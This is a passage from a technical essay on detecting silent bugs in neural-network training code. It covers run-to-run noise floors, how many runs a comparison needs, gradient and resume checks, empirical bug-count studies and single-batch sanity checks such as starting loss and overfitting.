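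Separate logs take a few lines of code and almost no storage. Logging raw values reveals an accidental minus sign only if the error occurs after the logging step. A sign error inside the reward function, or a reward model trained on swapped preference pairs, makes the score wrong before it can be logged, so someone has to read a few high-scoring and low-scoring replies to check whether the scores are reversed. Raw values also don't reveal later weighting errors, such as the extra factor of reply length in Hugging Face's library. Catching those requires a second log of each term's final contribution to the loss.

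## Telling a bug's effect from run-to-run variation

Even two correct runs differ by chance, so a team comparing a suspect run with an earlier one has to judge whether the gap is larger than chance alone would produce. The difference between correct runs is the noise floor, and comparing results will not reveal a bug whose effect is smaller than that.

### Sources of variation

Some of the randomness is deliberate. A training program usually starts a new network from random parameters and shuffles the training data. Many programs also use dropout, which sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. A random number generator makes all these choices from a starting number, the seed, so a program with a fixed seed makes the same choices in every run.

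Other variation comes from rounding. A computer rounds the result of every addition, so the order of the additions matters. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. GPUs split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and in some operations the partial results arrive in a different order each time.

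*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes two more causes of variation that a fixed seed doesn't remove. When several processes prepare training data in parallel, the order in which they finish can change the order of the examples. Some libraries also time several versions of an operation at the start of a run and keep the fastest, which may differ from run to run.

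Most frameworks have a deterministic mode that makes a program produce identical results each time it runs on one machine. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, explain why this doesn't hold across different hardware. Some chips round once when computing a × b + c, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same seed gives different random numbers on different platforms, and an ordinary data loader changes the order of examples when the number of GPUs changes. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) adds that the matrix units in NVIDIA's GPUs round in undocumented ways that differ between generations.

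Tiny differences grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the initial parameters leads to a vastly different final model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training a 300-million-parameter model five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the combined standard deviation would have been about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but either source alone seems to produce most of the spread, so fixing only one removes little of it.

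Making training fully deterministic doesn't settle whether a bug matters. Donaghy and colleagues trained their model so that anyone can recompute any training step on different hardware and get exactly the same bits. Recomputing steps can expose undisclosed data or a hidden change to the recipe, but it would reproduce a bug in the objective, because the auditor runs the same code. Fixing the bug also changes the calculation, so the fixed run diverges from the buggy one much as it would after a one-bit change. The difference between a single pair of deterministic runs therefore still mixes the bug's effect with chance.

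### How large the variation is

In 2020, Pham and colleagues trained the same image classifier 16 times on the same type of GPU with identical seeds. Its accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.8 points if the results are normally distributed. Accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%, so breaking a metric down by category, which helps to find hidden bugs, can also make it much noisier. Of the 901 researchers and practitioners the team surveyed, 83.8% were unaware or unsure that runs could vary in this way.

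In newer measurements on language models, run-to-run variation depends heavily on the metric. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the benchmark accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly across eight seeds, and still varied substantially when only the initial parameters differed. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found very little variation in held-out loss across five runs of a model with 111 million parameters, except at a constant, very high learning rate, where the loss sometimes spiked and some models never fully recovered. The results are compatible because that held-out loss averages over 1.1 billion tokens, while a typical benchmark has at most a few thousand questions.

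Fine-tuning can be noisier still. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 4.3 points (a variance of 18.22) across five seeds on one language task. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, three runs of one configuration with different seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. By then the team had built five more training sets to try to raise the score, and every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than the gap between the highest and lowest of these scores. But in all three runs the model reasoned almost entirely in Greek. A direct measure of the intended behavior can be much steadier than accuracy, so counting how many replies end properly should be a steadier way to check for a missing end token.

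The hardware used to run a benchmark also affects the score. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), changing the batch size and the number and generation of GPUs moved the accuracy of one finished 7-billion-parameter model by up to nine points.

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared accelerators from five manufacturers in *Mind the Gap*. They built 100,000 test networks by recombining parts of about 4,000 real ones, and ran them with the same random inputs on each accelerator. They counted two outputs as equal if they differed by no more than 0.0005 plus 0.01% of the value. By this standard, AMD's chip agreed with NVIDIA's in 99.8% of cases, Intel's in 99.6%, Huawei's in 95% and Apple's in 86%. They didn't train the networks, so the results don't show how much the accuracy of trained models would differ.

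Many of these disagreements came from faulty operations rather than rounding. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) describes matrix multiplications on Apple GPUs that fail on very large arrays without raising an error. The same failures recur across 11 releases of PyTorch, a widely used training library, so they are software faults. A team that measured its noise floor by comparing an Apple machine with an NVIDIA one could mistake such a fault for ordinary variation and set its tolerance too high.

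### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a team trains a faulty version and a repaired version n times each and compares the average scores. If single runs have standard deviation σ, the difference between the two averages has standard deviation σ√(2/n). At the usual 5% significance level, the team calls a difference real if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true effect δ must be another 0.84 of them larger:

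δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2 · 2.8² · σ²/δ² ≈ 16 σ²/δ²

The number of runs grows with the square of the noise and with the inverse square of the effect. The following table gives the runs needed per version, for a fairly steady benchmark and for the standard deviation of 4.4 points in the Greek fine-tuning experiment:

| Effect to detect | Runs if σ = 0.5 points | Runs if σ = 4.4 points |
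|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 | 310 |
| 0.5 points | 16 | 1,239 |
| 0.2 points | 100 | 7,744 |

The formula slightly underestimates how many runs are needed when that number is small, because it treats σ as known. A t-test, which accounts for σ being estimated from the same few runs, needs five or six runs instead of four. That estimate can also be far off. If scores are normally distributed, three runs with a standard deviation of 4.4 are compatible with a true σ from about 2.3 to 28.

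*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* uses the same formula with a stricter 90% power requirement, which raises the constant from 16 to 21. Detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs per version, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40, both more than the team could run.

Repeating complete training runs is impractical for large models. If a run occupies a company's computing cluster for a month, detecting an effect of 0.2 points when σ is 0.5 takes 200 runs, or almost 17 years. Even detecting a one-point effect, which needs four runs per version, would take eight months. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports single runs for this reason, even though its model has only 1.6 billion parameters. Its researchers estimated the noise by repeating only the last 10% of training with three different sets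 of data. The average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the three runs shared the first 90% of training, so this figure probably understates the variation between complete runs.

The formula also requires a repaired version to compare with. A team that doesn't yet know about a bug has only the faulty version, and repeating its training runs only measures the same wrong objective more precisely.

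### Comparing a single training step

Small differences between runs have no time to grow in a single step, so a much smaller error stands out. Wen and colleagues, the Amazon group, use this in their step check. It takes the first layers of the released model, enough to include every type of layer, and trains them for one step on a fixed set of examples. A reference implementation, usually the model's own code from Hugging Face, computes the same step on a CPU in 32-bit precision, one document at a time. For each group of parameters, such as those of the attention component, the check then computes

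s = |g − g_ref| / |g_ref|

Here g is the gradient from the training framework, g_ref is the gradient from the reference, and the bars denote the length of a vector. A value of 0.01 means the error is 1% as long as the correct gradient.

A correct program also has an error above zero, since it normally trains in a less precise number format such as bf16. Wen and colleagues therefore measure two noise floors in the same unit. F₁ is the value of s between two runs of the unchanged training recipe. F₂ is its value between the reference in bf16 and the reference in 32-bit precision. A group of parameters fails if

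s > 4 · max(F₁, F₂)

If F₁ is 0.2% and F₂ is 1%, a group fails when its error exceeds 4%. In the DeepSeek-V4-Flash bug, some of the attention component's weights received eight times their correct gradient, which is an error of 700% for those weights. If their correct gradient were 1% as long as that of the whole group, the group's error would be 7% and the check would catch the bug. At 0.5%, the error would be 3.5% and the bug would pass. Smaller groups would dilute such errors less, but they require more comparisons, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm.

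Wen and colleagues examined the factor of 4 on three models and three frameworks. Where they knew of no defect, the error of the unchanged recipe was at most 3.44 times the larger noise floor, 14% below the limit of 4. Where a step had a known defect and failed the check, the error was at least 4.35 times the floor, 9% above the limit.

The margin is thinner than these figures suggest, because the 4.35 covers only defects that failed, which by definition have errors above 4 times the floor. A defect with an error of 3 times the floor would have passed and been left out of the calibration. The results suggest that the limit rarely causes false alarms, but they don't show how many defects it misses. Measuring that would require inserting defects of known size into a correct step, as Wen and colleagues already do for their checks of the loss calculation and the optimizer.

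An error small enough to pass a check can still matter if it is always in the same direction. Rounding errors partly cancel over many steps, but a constant 3% error in the gradient does not.

### A resumed run

Comparing longer runs can also reveal small effects if the runs differ only in the suspected fault. Wen and colleagues found that repeated, uninterrupted runs of GLM-5.3-Flash had losses within 0.02% of each other. When they stopped a run and resumed it from a checkpoint, its loss differed from an uninterrupted run's by up to 3.7%, or 185 times that variation. The program had failed to restore the optimizer's step count when the optimizer's state was stored in CPU memory.

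Adam-type optimizers need the step count, t, because their running averages, m and v, start at zero and are too small at first. With the usual settings, Adam corrects for this by dividing m by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and v by 1 − 0.999ᵗ. Late in training, both divisors are almost exactly 1. Wen and colleagues don't say what the count was after the resume. If it restarted at 1 while m and v kept their saved values, the correction would make m ten times too large and v a thousand times too large. The update, m/√v, would then shrink to 32% of its proper size. It would fall to about 15% after ten steps and would still be about 20% too small after 1,000.

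A difference of 3.7% is easy to overlook on an ordinary loss curve, since the loss often varies more than that from one batch to the next. It stands out only when compared with the 0.02% noise floor that Wen and colleagues measured. Similarly, Tran and Dang's two correct training programs came within 0.134% of each other, so the earlier 5.8% gap from the wrong chat format is easy to recognize as a fault. NVIDIA's procedure for verifying models in its Megatron-Bridge library accepts a resumed run that stays within 1% of an uninterrupted one. It would catch a difference of 3.7% but pass one of 0.5%, which is 25 times Wen and colleagues' noise floor.

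Their save-and-resume check avoids having to choose a tolerance. It compares the program's state right after loading with its state when it was saved, bit by bit, and counts any difference as a failure. This check was the first to find all five of the resume problems in their tests.

### Setting a bound from repeated runs

Many software projects have automatic tests that train a small model and require its accuracy or error to stay within a fixed bound. Developers often choose the bound by intuition. *FLEX* (Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, 2021) introduced a tool that derives it from repeated runs. In one of the paper's examples, a test draws random samples and requires their distance from the correct distribution to be below 0.1. The test failed in 17 of 500 runs of unchanged code. The largest distance observed was 0.15, but a later run could exceed that, and a bound as loose as 1.0 would let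 serious bugs through.

FLEX ran the test 100 times and fitted a curve to only the largest values, with a statistical method also used to estimate the risk of rare floods. According to the curve, the distance should stay below 0.2 in 99.9% of runs, so 0.2 became the new bound. A million further samples were consistent with this estimate. Of 35 tests that failed at random, FLEX proposed new bounds for 19 and automatic reruns for nine. The other seven already had looser bounds than FLEX estimated.

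FLEX assumes that the code is correct. If a bug spoils 3% of runs, FLEX treats those failures as noise and loosens the bound until nearly all runs pass. Similarly, an intermittent fault in the training framework could make the two runs that define F₁ differ more, which would raise the step check's limit for everything else.

The choice of bound trades false alarms against missed bugs. Suppose a test result is normally distributed, and a bug makes it worse by a fixed number of standard deviations without changing its spread. For a test that runs once, the rates are as follows:

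| Bound, in standard deviations from the mean | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Missed bugs, shift of 3 | Missed bugs, shift of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 16% | less than 0.01% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 84% | 2% |

A project with hundreds of tests can't tolerate 23 false alarms per 1,000 runs, so its developers tend to choose loose bounds and miss the smaller bugs. *FASER* (Xia, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) found that 23 of 87 tests from 22 projects could have tighter bounds and still have a more than 99% chance of passing correct code. One of the tests covers an attack that alters a classifier's inputs to change its answers, and it passes if the classifier keeps its original answer on fewer than half of the altered inputs. Changing a minus to a plus in the attack's code weakened the attack, but the fraction of unchanged answers stayed below one half, so the test still passed.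 FASER proposed lowering the bound from 0.5 to 0.29.

To choose a bound, FASER inserts many small bugs and estimates how likely the test is to catch them. It made 62 faulty versions of the attack code, 13 of which clearly changed the results. Across the 23 tests, the tighter bounds raised the average chance of catching such a bug by about 16 percentage points. The method runs the correct code and every faulty version many times, so it suits tests that finish quickly. Full training runs of a large model would take too much compute, but a single training step might not.

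## What studies of silent bugs have counted

Researchers who inject bugs can measure how often a test or a training curve reveals them, but they choose which mistakes to insert. To find out which mistakes programmers make, several groups have collected bugs from question forums and public code and sorted them by cause and effect. Their counts roughly indicate how common silent bugs are, but give a much vaguer idea of how many affect the training objective.

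### Counts of all kinds of bugs

In *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (2019), Islam, Nguyen and colleagues collected bugs from programs that used Caffe, Keras, TensorFlow, Theano or Torch. They started with 2,716 Stack Overflow posts that were tagged with one of these libraries, included code and had a vote score of at least 5. They counted a post as a bug if the best answer corrected how the program used the library, which left 415. They also took a random sample of 500 GitHub commits with "fix" in the title and found 555 bugs in them, 348 of which were in Keras programs.

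More than 66% of the Stack Overflow bugs crashed the program. About 12% caused "incorrect functionality", which the researchers define as unexpected behavior without an error or warning. Most of the others led to poor accuracy or corrupted the data inside the network. A fair estimate of the share of silent bugs is about 30%, which is the total for incorrect functionality, poor accuracy and corrupted data after weighting each library by its number of bugs.

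The GitHub bugs look different from those on Stack Overflow. On GitHub, 92% of the bugs in TensorFlow programs cause crashes, but only 16% of those in Torch programs do. Incorrect functionality is the effect of 11% of Theano bugs on Stack Overflow and 59% on GitHub. Islam and colleagues still conclude that bugs from the two sites have similar effects, because a t-test found no significant difference. The test compared only five libraries, so it could easily miss a large difference.

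*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova and colleagues, 2020) draws on 375 bugs and interviews with 20 developers. Interviews can reveal bugs that nobody posted publicly. The researchers did not study symptoms, so the taxonomy does not report what share of the bugs were silent.

A bug in a library can affect every program that uses it. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs*, studied 1,000 library bugs, 250 each from TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and DL4J. They searched each project for accepted code changes labeled with a word such as "fix", "error" or "flaw", and read 1,250 of them. The most common cause was a wrongly implemented algorithm (152 bugs), followed by mistakes in data types (142) and misconfiguration (134). The misconfiguration bugs involve compiling the library, installing it or making it work with other software,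 and most of them probably have nothing to do with what a model learns.

Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, estimate that at most 47 of Chen and colleagues' 250 TensorFlow bugs (19%) were silent. They reach 47 by adding the bugs that gave wrong results to those that only made programs slow or wasteful.

### Counts of silent bugs

Tambon and colleagues studied silent bugs because earlier researchers had not looked at them separately. They took all 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, by then TensorFlow's high-level interface, from the project's GitHub page. Three reviewers read each report and voted on whether it described a real, reproducible silent bug that the developers had fixed. All three agreed on 57 reports, and another 79 got only one or two votes. After discussion, they kept 77 reports in total.

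That is 6.6% of the reports, but it isn't the silent share of Keras bugs, because the rejected reports can also include users' own mistakes and bugs that nobody could reproduce. The researchers sorted the 77 by their effect on a user's program:

| Effect | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 23 | The average loss ignores that the last batch is smaller |
| Wrong parameter setting | 16 | The optimizer keeps its old learning rate after the program changes it |
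| Wrong displayed message | 15 | The progress bar floods the screen with equals signs |
| Wrong save or reload | 10 | Accuracy drops from 100% to 50% after the program saves and reloads a model |
| Wrong shape | 6 | The library gives an incorrect output shape for a custom layer |
| Slower or heavier computation | 4 | Repeated evaluation runs 25 times slower than in the previous major version |
| Wrong structure | 3 | The model contains duplicate layers |

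They also gave each bug an impact level. Level 1 bugs affect only the display, level 2 bugs affect information about the model, level 3 bugs affect how it runs with little change in its output, and level 4 bugs change its results. Thirteen of the 23 wrong calculations were level 4.

To check these categories, the researchers emailed a survey to 4,187 addresses and posted it on Reddit. Of the 103 developers who answered, 72.8% considered silent bugs more problematic than bugs that stop a program or raise an error. Fewer than one in 40 email recipients replied, and developers who had bad experiences with silent bugs may have been more likely to respond.

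Hong, Sun and colleagues, in *Investigating and Detecting Silent Bugs in PyTorch Programs* (2024), studied users' own code. They gathered 14,523 posts from PyTorch's official forum, mainly the most viewed ones with a solution, plus posts that contained words such as "loss", "accuracy" or "slower". They then used a chatbot to filter the posts, keeping only those it accepted twice. In a trial on 200 posts, it had classified 74.4% correctly. The researchers read the remaining 14% or so and chose 365. The chatbot probably rejected many suitable posts, so 365 is likely an undercount.

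The most common causes were a wrong loss or activation function (62 bugs), a missing or misplaced training step, such as clearing the old gradient (56), and code that broke the chain of operations that PyTorch follows to compute gradients (47). About half of the posts, 181, fit one of 14 recurring code patterns. The researchers built a checker for 12 of these patterns, and it caught 85.3% of 129 faulty snippets. All of the snippets came from posts that fit one of those 12 patterns, so the figure doesn't apply to silent bugs in general.

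In *Training with Confidence* (2025), Jiang, Zhou and colleagues collected 88 silent training errors before designing TrainCheck, a tool that checks a run against rules inferred from other training programs. They took 70 errors from GitHub bug reports, 16 from forums and two from companies' accounts of large training runs, keeping only well-documented errors with a known cause. Of the 88, 32% were in user code, 32% in the training framework, 12% in mathematical operations, 12% in hardware or drivers and 8% in the compiler, while 4% had other causes.

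These shares depend heavily on where the researchers looked. Most of the 70 GitHub reports come from libraries' issue pages, where people report faults in the library but rarely mistakes in their own programs. A sample of private training code would probably contain a larger share of user mistakes.

The counts also depend on the search terms. Jiang and colleagues searched GitHub for "silent" and "correctness". Hong and colleagues searched the PyTorch forum's solved posts for "silent bugs" and found one post. Users tend to describe what they see, such as a stuck loss, and wouldn't necessarily call the bug silent.

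The newest count concerns PyTorch's compiler, which translates a model's code into faster machine code as the program runs. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li et al., 2026) examined 296 bug reports that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority between April 2024 and April 2025. In 57 of them, or 19.2%, the compiler made a model give wrong outputs without an error. Only compiler crashes were more common, with 58 reports. The 57 make up 41.3% of the 138 reports about the compiler, while an earlier study of other compilers found wrong outputs in 26.3% of bugs.

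These figures reflect urgency more than frequency, because developers decide which reports deserve high priority and wrong results are an obvious candidate. The 19.2% also excludes wrong outputs from the rest of PyTorch, so it isn't the share of all high-priority bugs that are silent.

### How many bugs affected the objective

Bugs that only cost time are easy to pick out. They make up four of Tambon and colleagues' 77 bugs and 23 of Hong and colleagues' 365. Objective bugs are much harder to find in these counts, because the researchers did not give them a category of their own. The nearest categories are as follows:

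| Study | Nearest category | Why it doesn't settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | Data bugs, 26% of the Stack Overflow bugs | Many are wrongly formatted inputs that cause a crash |
| Chen and colleagues | Wrongly implemented algorithms, 152 of 1,000 | Covers algorithms of all kinds, even memory management |
| Tambon and colleagues | Wrong calculation, 23 of 77 | Includes errors that affect only the reported numbers |
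| Hong and colleagues | Wrong loss or activation function, 62 of 365 | Leaves out labels and masks |
| Jiang and colleagues | Errors in user code, 32% of 88 | Includes missing function calls and badly chosen settings |
| Li and colleagues | None | Sorts bugs by the part of the compiler that failed |

A bug's category can be misleading, as the Keras bug in the average loss shows. With three examples and a batch size of 2, the first batch holds two examples and the second one. If their average losses are 10 and 9, the correct average is (2 × 10 + 9)/3, or about 9.67, but Keras reported 9.5. The mistake is in code that calculates a loss, but the gradients came from the correct values, so the model trained on the intended objective. Tambon and colleagues also recorded which of 14 components each bug was in, one of them being the loss functions. That doesn't help much either, since a bug in another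 component can also change the training loss.

The study could identify an exact cause for only 29 of the 77 bugs, because the others had no specific code change that fixed them. One example is a mask that the model did not apply correctly. The loss may have included tokens it should have excluded, but networks also use masks internally to ignore padding.

Hong and colleagues' 62 bugs come closest to a count of objective bugs, and they describe the typical mistakes. Many classifiers produce a score for each class, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities. PyTorch's usual classification loss applies softmax itself, so a programmer who also adds it to the network applies it twice. The second softmax then receives numbers between 0 and 1. With ten classes, the highest probability it can give the right class is

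e / (e + 9) ≈ 0.23

The loss therefore can't fall below about 1.46. It still falls toward this floor from 2.30, the value for equal probabilities, and the network can give the right class the highest score, so accuracy may look reasonable. Only someone who knows that the loss should approach zero would notice the floor.

Another common mistake pairs the loss function NLLLoss, which expects the logarithms of probabilities, with a sigmoid, which maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1. NLLLoss returns the negative of the network's output for the correct class. The network can reach the lowest possible loss, −1, by giving every class a 1, so minimizing the loss doesn't require it to tell the classes apart. The negative values are a warning sign, but the loss curve still slopes downward.

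The true number of objective bugs could be lower or higher than 62. Some programmers may have deliberately chosen an unsuitable loss function and coded it correctly, which is a poor choice but not an objective bug. But the researchers also attributed 59 other bugs to data handling, and some of these may have given the network wrong labels. If all 59 changed the objective, the total would be 121, or a third of the sample. The study has no category for rewards or for the loss masks that language models need, so it provides little evidence about today's fine-tuning runs.

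Jiang and colleagues give an unsuitable loss function as an example of a user's mistake, but don't say how many of their 88 errors had this cause. Li and colleagues sort 116 compiler bugs into faults in operators, memory management and the capture of the model's code. Such a bug can ruin training even when the loss function is correct, and one kept the language model OLMo from converging. A bug could also change the loss if the program compiles its loss function with the model, but the categories don't show how often this happened.

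### The selection problem

Somebody noticed every bug in these samples. In most cases that person also reported the bug, and someone else then diagnosed it. Even reported bugs can be left out of a sample. Li and colleagues found 2,542 closed reports that mention the compiler, 253 of which described wrong outputs. They dropped 93 that the developers hadn't confirmed as bugs, 34 duplicates and 10 without a clear cause, and analyzed the remaining 116.

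Many more bugs probably go unreported. In 198 of Hong and colleagues' 365 posts (54%), the symptom was an abnormal loss or accuracy, such as a loss that stopped falling or turned into an error value. A user whose model trains smoothly on a faulty objective has less reason to ask for help. One developer in Tambon and colleagues' survey said of one type of silent bug, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway".

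The share of bug type i in a sample is

sᵢ = rᵢqᵢ / Σⱼ rⱼqⱼ

where rᵢ is the number of such bugs that programmers make and qᵢ is the chance that one of them ends up in the sample. Suppose programmers make 1,000 bugs that crash and 1,000 objective bugs, and that half of the crashes but only 2% of the objective bugs reach the sample. It then contains 500 crashes and 20 objective bugs, so objective bugs seem to make up 4% of the total when they really make up half. If programmers make only 100 objective bugs and 20% of them reach the sample, the result is again 500 and 20. A count of reported bugs can't distinguish between these cases.

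Tambon and colleagues found some evidence that the reported mix of bugs differs from what developers encounter. They ranked their seven categories by the number of bugs in the sample and by the share of surveyed developers who had encountered them. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.24, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. More developers had encountered slow or wasteful computation (55%) than any other type, but it accounts for only four of the 77 bugs. The researchers suggest that developers fix serious bugs sooner, and their sample contains only fixed bugs. With seven categories, a correlation this weak could be due to chance. The survey also misses undetected bugs, because developers can report only the ones they noticed.

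Researchers can also search for bugs that nobody has reported. Li and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to alter existing test programs, and it exposed 23 new wrong-output bugs in PyTorch's compiler. The developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority. TrainCheck exposed six unknown bugs in popular training libraries, and the Amazon group led by Wen found 61 problems in its tests of training frameworks. These searches show that serious bugs go unreported in widely used software, but each is limited by what its method can detect. On Li and colleagues' benchmark of known compiler bugs, five earlier testing tools together detected 33.8% of the bugs and none of those that arose while the compiler was capturing the model's code.

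Studies that inject bugs avoid the reporting problem because the researchers know how many they inserted and can count how many go unnoticed. Jia and colleagues' experiment on the movie-review classifier worked this way. It helps to estimate q, but not r, because a program generated the bugs. Measuring r would require carefully auditing a random sample of real training programs, including those whose owners have no complaints.

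## Checks on a single batch before training

A team can test part of its training program in seconds, with only the model and one batch of data. Practitioners recommended these tests long before anyone measured how well they work. *cs231n Neural Networks Part 3 Learning and Evaluation* (2015), an outline of lecture notes from a Stanford course, has a section on sanity checks before learning. Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* arranges such tests into a procedure.

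### The starting loss

An untrained classifier has no reason to prefer any class, so it should give each of C classes a probability of about 1/C. The loss is then

−ln(1/C) = ln C

A model that assigns equal probability to every class has a cross-entropy loss equal to the natural logarithm of the number of classes. This is 2.30 for ten classes and 10.8 for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The program passes the check if its loss on the first batch, before any update, is close to this value.

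Several mistakes in the loss change its starting value. A program that sums the loss over 32 examples instead of averaging it starts at 73.7 rather than 2.30. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, detect this by duplicating every example in the batch and checking whether the loss doubles. A language-model program that divides the summed loss by all tokens, when only a fifth of them count, starts at about 2.2 instead of 10.8. Pairing NLLLoss with a sigmoid, the mistake described earlier, gives about −0.5, because the sigmoid turns a score of zero into 0.5 and NLLLoss negates it.

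Some correct programs start with a loss other than ln C, the loss from assigning equal probability to each of C classes. If 10% of the examples are positive, Karpathy recommends setting the final layer so that the network starts by predicting 10%, which gives a loss of about 0.33 instead of 0.69. Two families of image classifiers in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, start at two to six times ln C with ten classes because their default settings make them overconfident. For a pretrained model, ln C is irrelevant, and the team has to know the released model's normal loss. Checking against that loss would have caught the transposed weights in gpt-oss-20b.

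The starting loss can't reveal wrong labels, because a model that gives all C classes equal probability has a loss of ln C whatever the labels are. It can't reveal a wrong loss mask either, since the average over any selection of tokens is still about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000.

### Gradients and independence

The next test runs one backward pass and checks that every trainable parameter receives a gradient. It then takes one optimizer step and checks that every trainable parameter has changed and every frozen one has not. A typical failure occurs when a program creates the optimizer before replacing the network's final layer. The optimizer still holds the old layer's parameters, so the new layer never learns.

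A missing gradient usually means that the code never uses the parameter or an operation disconnected it from the loss. A gradient of exactly zero can be harmless. For example, some networks start with their final layer at zero, and because the backward pass multiplies by that layer's weights, all earlier layers get zero gradients on the first step. *torchtest2*, the paper on automatic checks for model code, therefore treats a missing gradient as a failure and a zero gradient as a warning.

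The tool can also run this test without a loss function. It multiplies each output by a random number and adds the results. A plain sum wouldn't work for a network that ends in a softmax, because the outputs always sum to 1 and the gradient of the sum is zero for every parameter.

The third test checks that the output for one example doesn't depend on the others in the batch. Karpathy's post suggests summing the outputs for example i and running the backward pass to the inputs. Only input i should have a nonzero gradient. This doesn't work directly on token IDs, because integers have no gradient. *torchtest2* replaces the first example with a copy of the second and compares the outputs of all the others before and after. They should be identical, and it warns about any change larger than a millionth of the typical output. Some correct models also fail, such as those that learn by comparing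 every image in a batch with every caption.

This test exposed a bug in GCViT, an image classifier in the widely used library timm. GCViT divides each image into windows, computes one summary of the whole image, and copies the summary to each window. With two images, A and B, and two windows each, the code stores the windows in the order A, A, B, B but copies the summaries in the order A, B, A, B. The second window of image A therefore gets the summary of image B.

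In *torchtest2*, Grzegorz Gwardys ran the classifier on each image alone and then in a batch of four. The output scores differed by up to 0.01, while a typical score was about 0.21. For an ordinary vision transformer, the difference was at most 0.0000001. Changing one function call so that the summaries follow the order of the windows removed the fault. The fault made the model's predictions depend on which images shared a batch, but it was not an objective bug, because the labels and the loss were correct. According to the paper, neither loss nor accuracy curves would show it.

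The gradient version of the test can also check whether a text model has access to the token it is supposed to predict. The output that the code scores against token t should depend only on tokens before t. A language model's output at position t is allowed to depend on token t, as long as the code scores it against token t + 1. If the code doesn't shift the labels, it scores that output against token t instead, and a test of the network alone can miss the mistake.

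### Overfitting one batch

The last test is to train the network on the same few examples until it memorizes them. Karpathy uses as few as two examples, turns off data augmentation (random changes to the inputs), and makes the network larger if necessary. The loss should reach its lowest possible value, usually about zero, and the predictions should line up exactly with the labels when plotted. Ben Braiek and Khomh require 100% accuracy, or errors of about 0.001 when the outputs are continuous numbers. The course Full Stack Deep Learning teaches students to overfit a single batch and then reproduce a known result.

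The lowest possible loss can be above zero. If two training texts begin with the same words and then diverge, the model does best by giving each continuation a 50% chance, so its average loss on the first token where they differ can't fall below 0.69.

Which bugs the test catches depends on its pass rule. If a program passes when the loss falls by 10%, a language model whose loss starts at 10.8 passes at 9.7, when it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 17,000. It can get there without reading its input, by learning which tokens are common in the batch. The double softmax from the PyTorch forum posts also passes, because its loss can fall from 2.30 to 1.46, a drop of 37%. It fails a rule that requires the loss to approach zero.

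Karpathy's procedure includes a separate test for models that ignore their input. The team trains the same network with all inputs set to zero, which should give a worse result than training on the real data.

### Why wrong targets pass

Overfitting one batch shows that data can flow through the network, gradients come back, and the optimizer can drive the implemented loss down. The test does not check whether that loss matches the intended objective.

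Suppose the data code makes the earlier off-by-one error on a batch of four pictures (a cat, a dog, a ship and a truck), so the cat is labeled "dog". The starting loss is 2.30, every parameter gets a gradient, and each output depends only on its own picture. A network that can memorize random labels learns these four in a few steps, and the loss approaches zero. The predictions also match the labels when plotted, because both contain the mistake.

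Karpathy's advice to inspect the data immediately before it enters the network would reveal the problem. When the team converts the batch back into pictures and labels, someone would see a cat labeled "dog". Karpathy considers this the only reliable place to look, since later steps in the data code could change what an earlier inspection showed.

A mask that drops the end token also passes these checks. An untrained language model still starts with a loss near 10.8 and still memorizes the rest of the reply. The team can expose the bug by giving the overfitted model the question from the batch and letting it generate. The model should repeat the memorized answer and stop, but if the mask dropped the end token, it will probably keep generating. This test works best on a model that was untrained before the batch, since a chat model may already have been trained to stop.

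Swapped preference pairs are just as easy to memorize as correct ones, so they pass as well.

Overfitting a single batch exposes an objective bug if the bug makes the expected minimum loss unreachable, as the double softmax does, or changes that minimum. An inverted sign sends a squared error far below zero, but a check that only requires the loss to fall would miss it. If the code caps the loss instead of the gradient, detection depends on the cap. With a cap of 1 and a ten-class network whose loss starts at 2.30, nearly every example is above the cap, so almost no gradient flows and the loss stays at 1. With a cap of 5, the network memorizes the batch and the bug goes unnoticed until training reaches harder examples.

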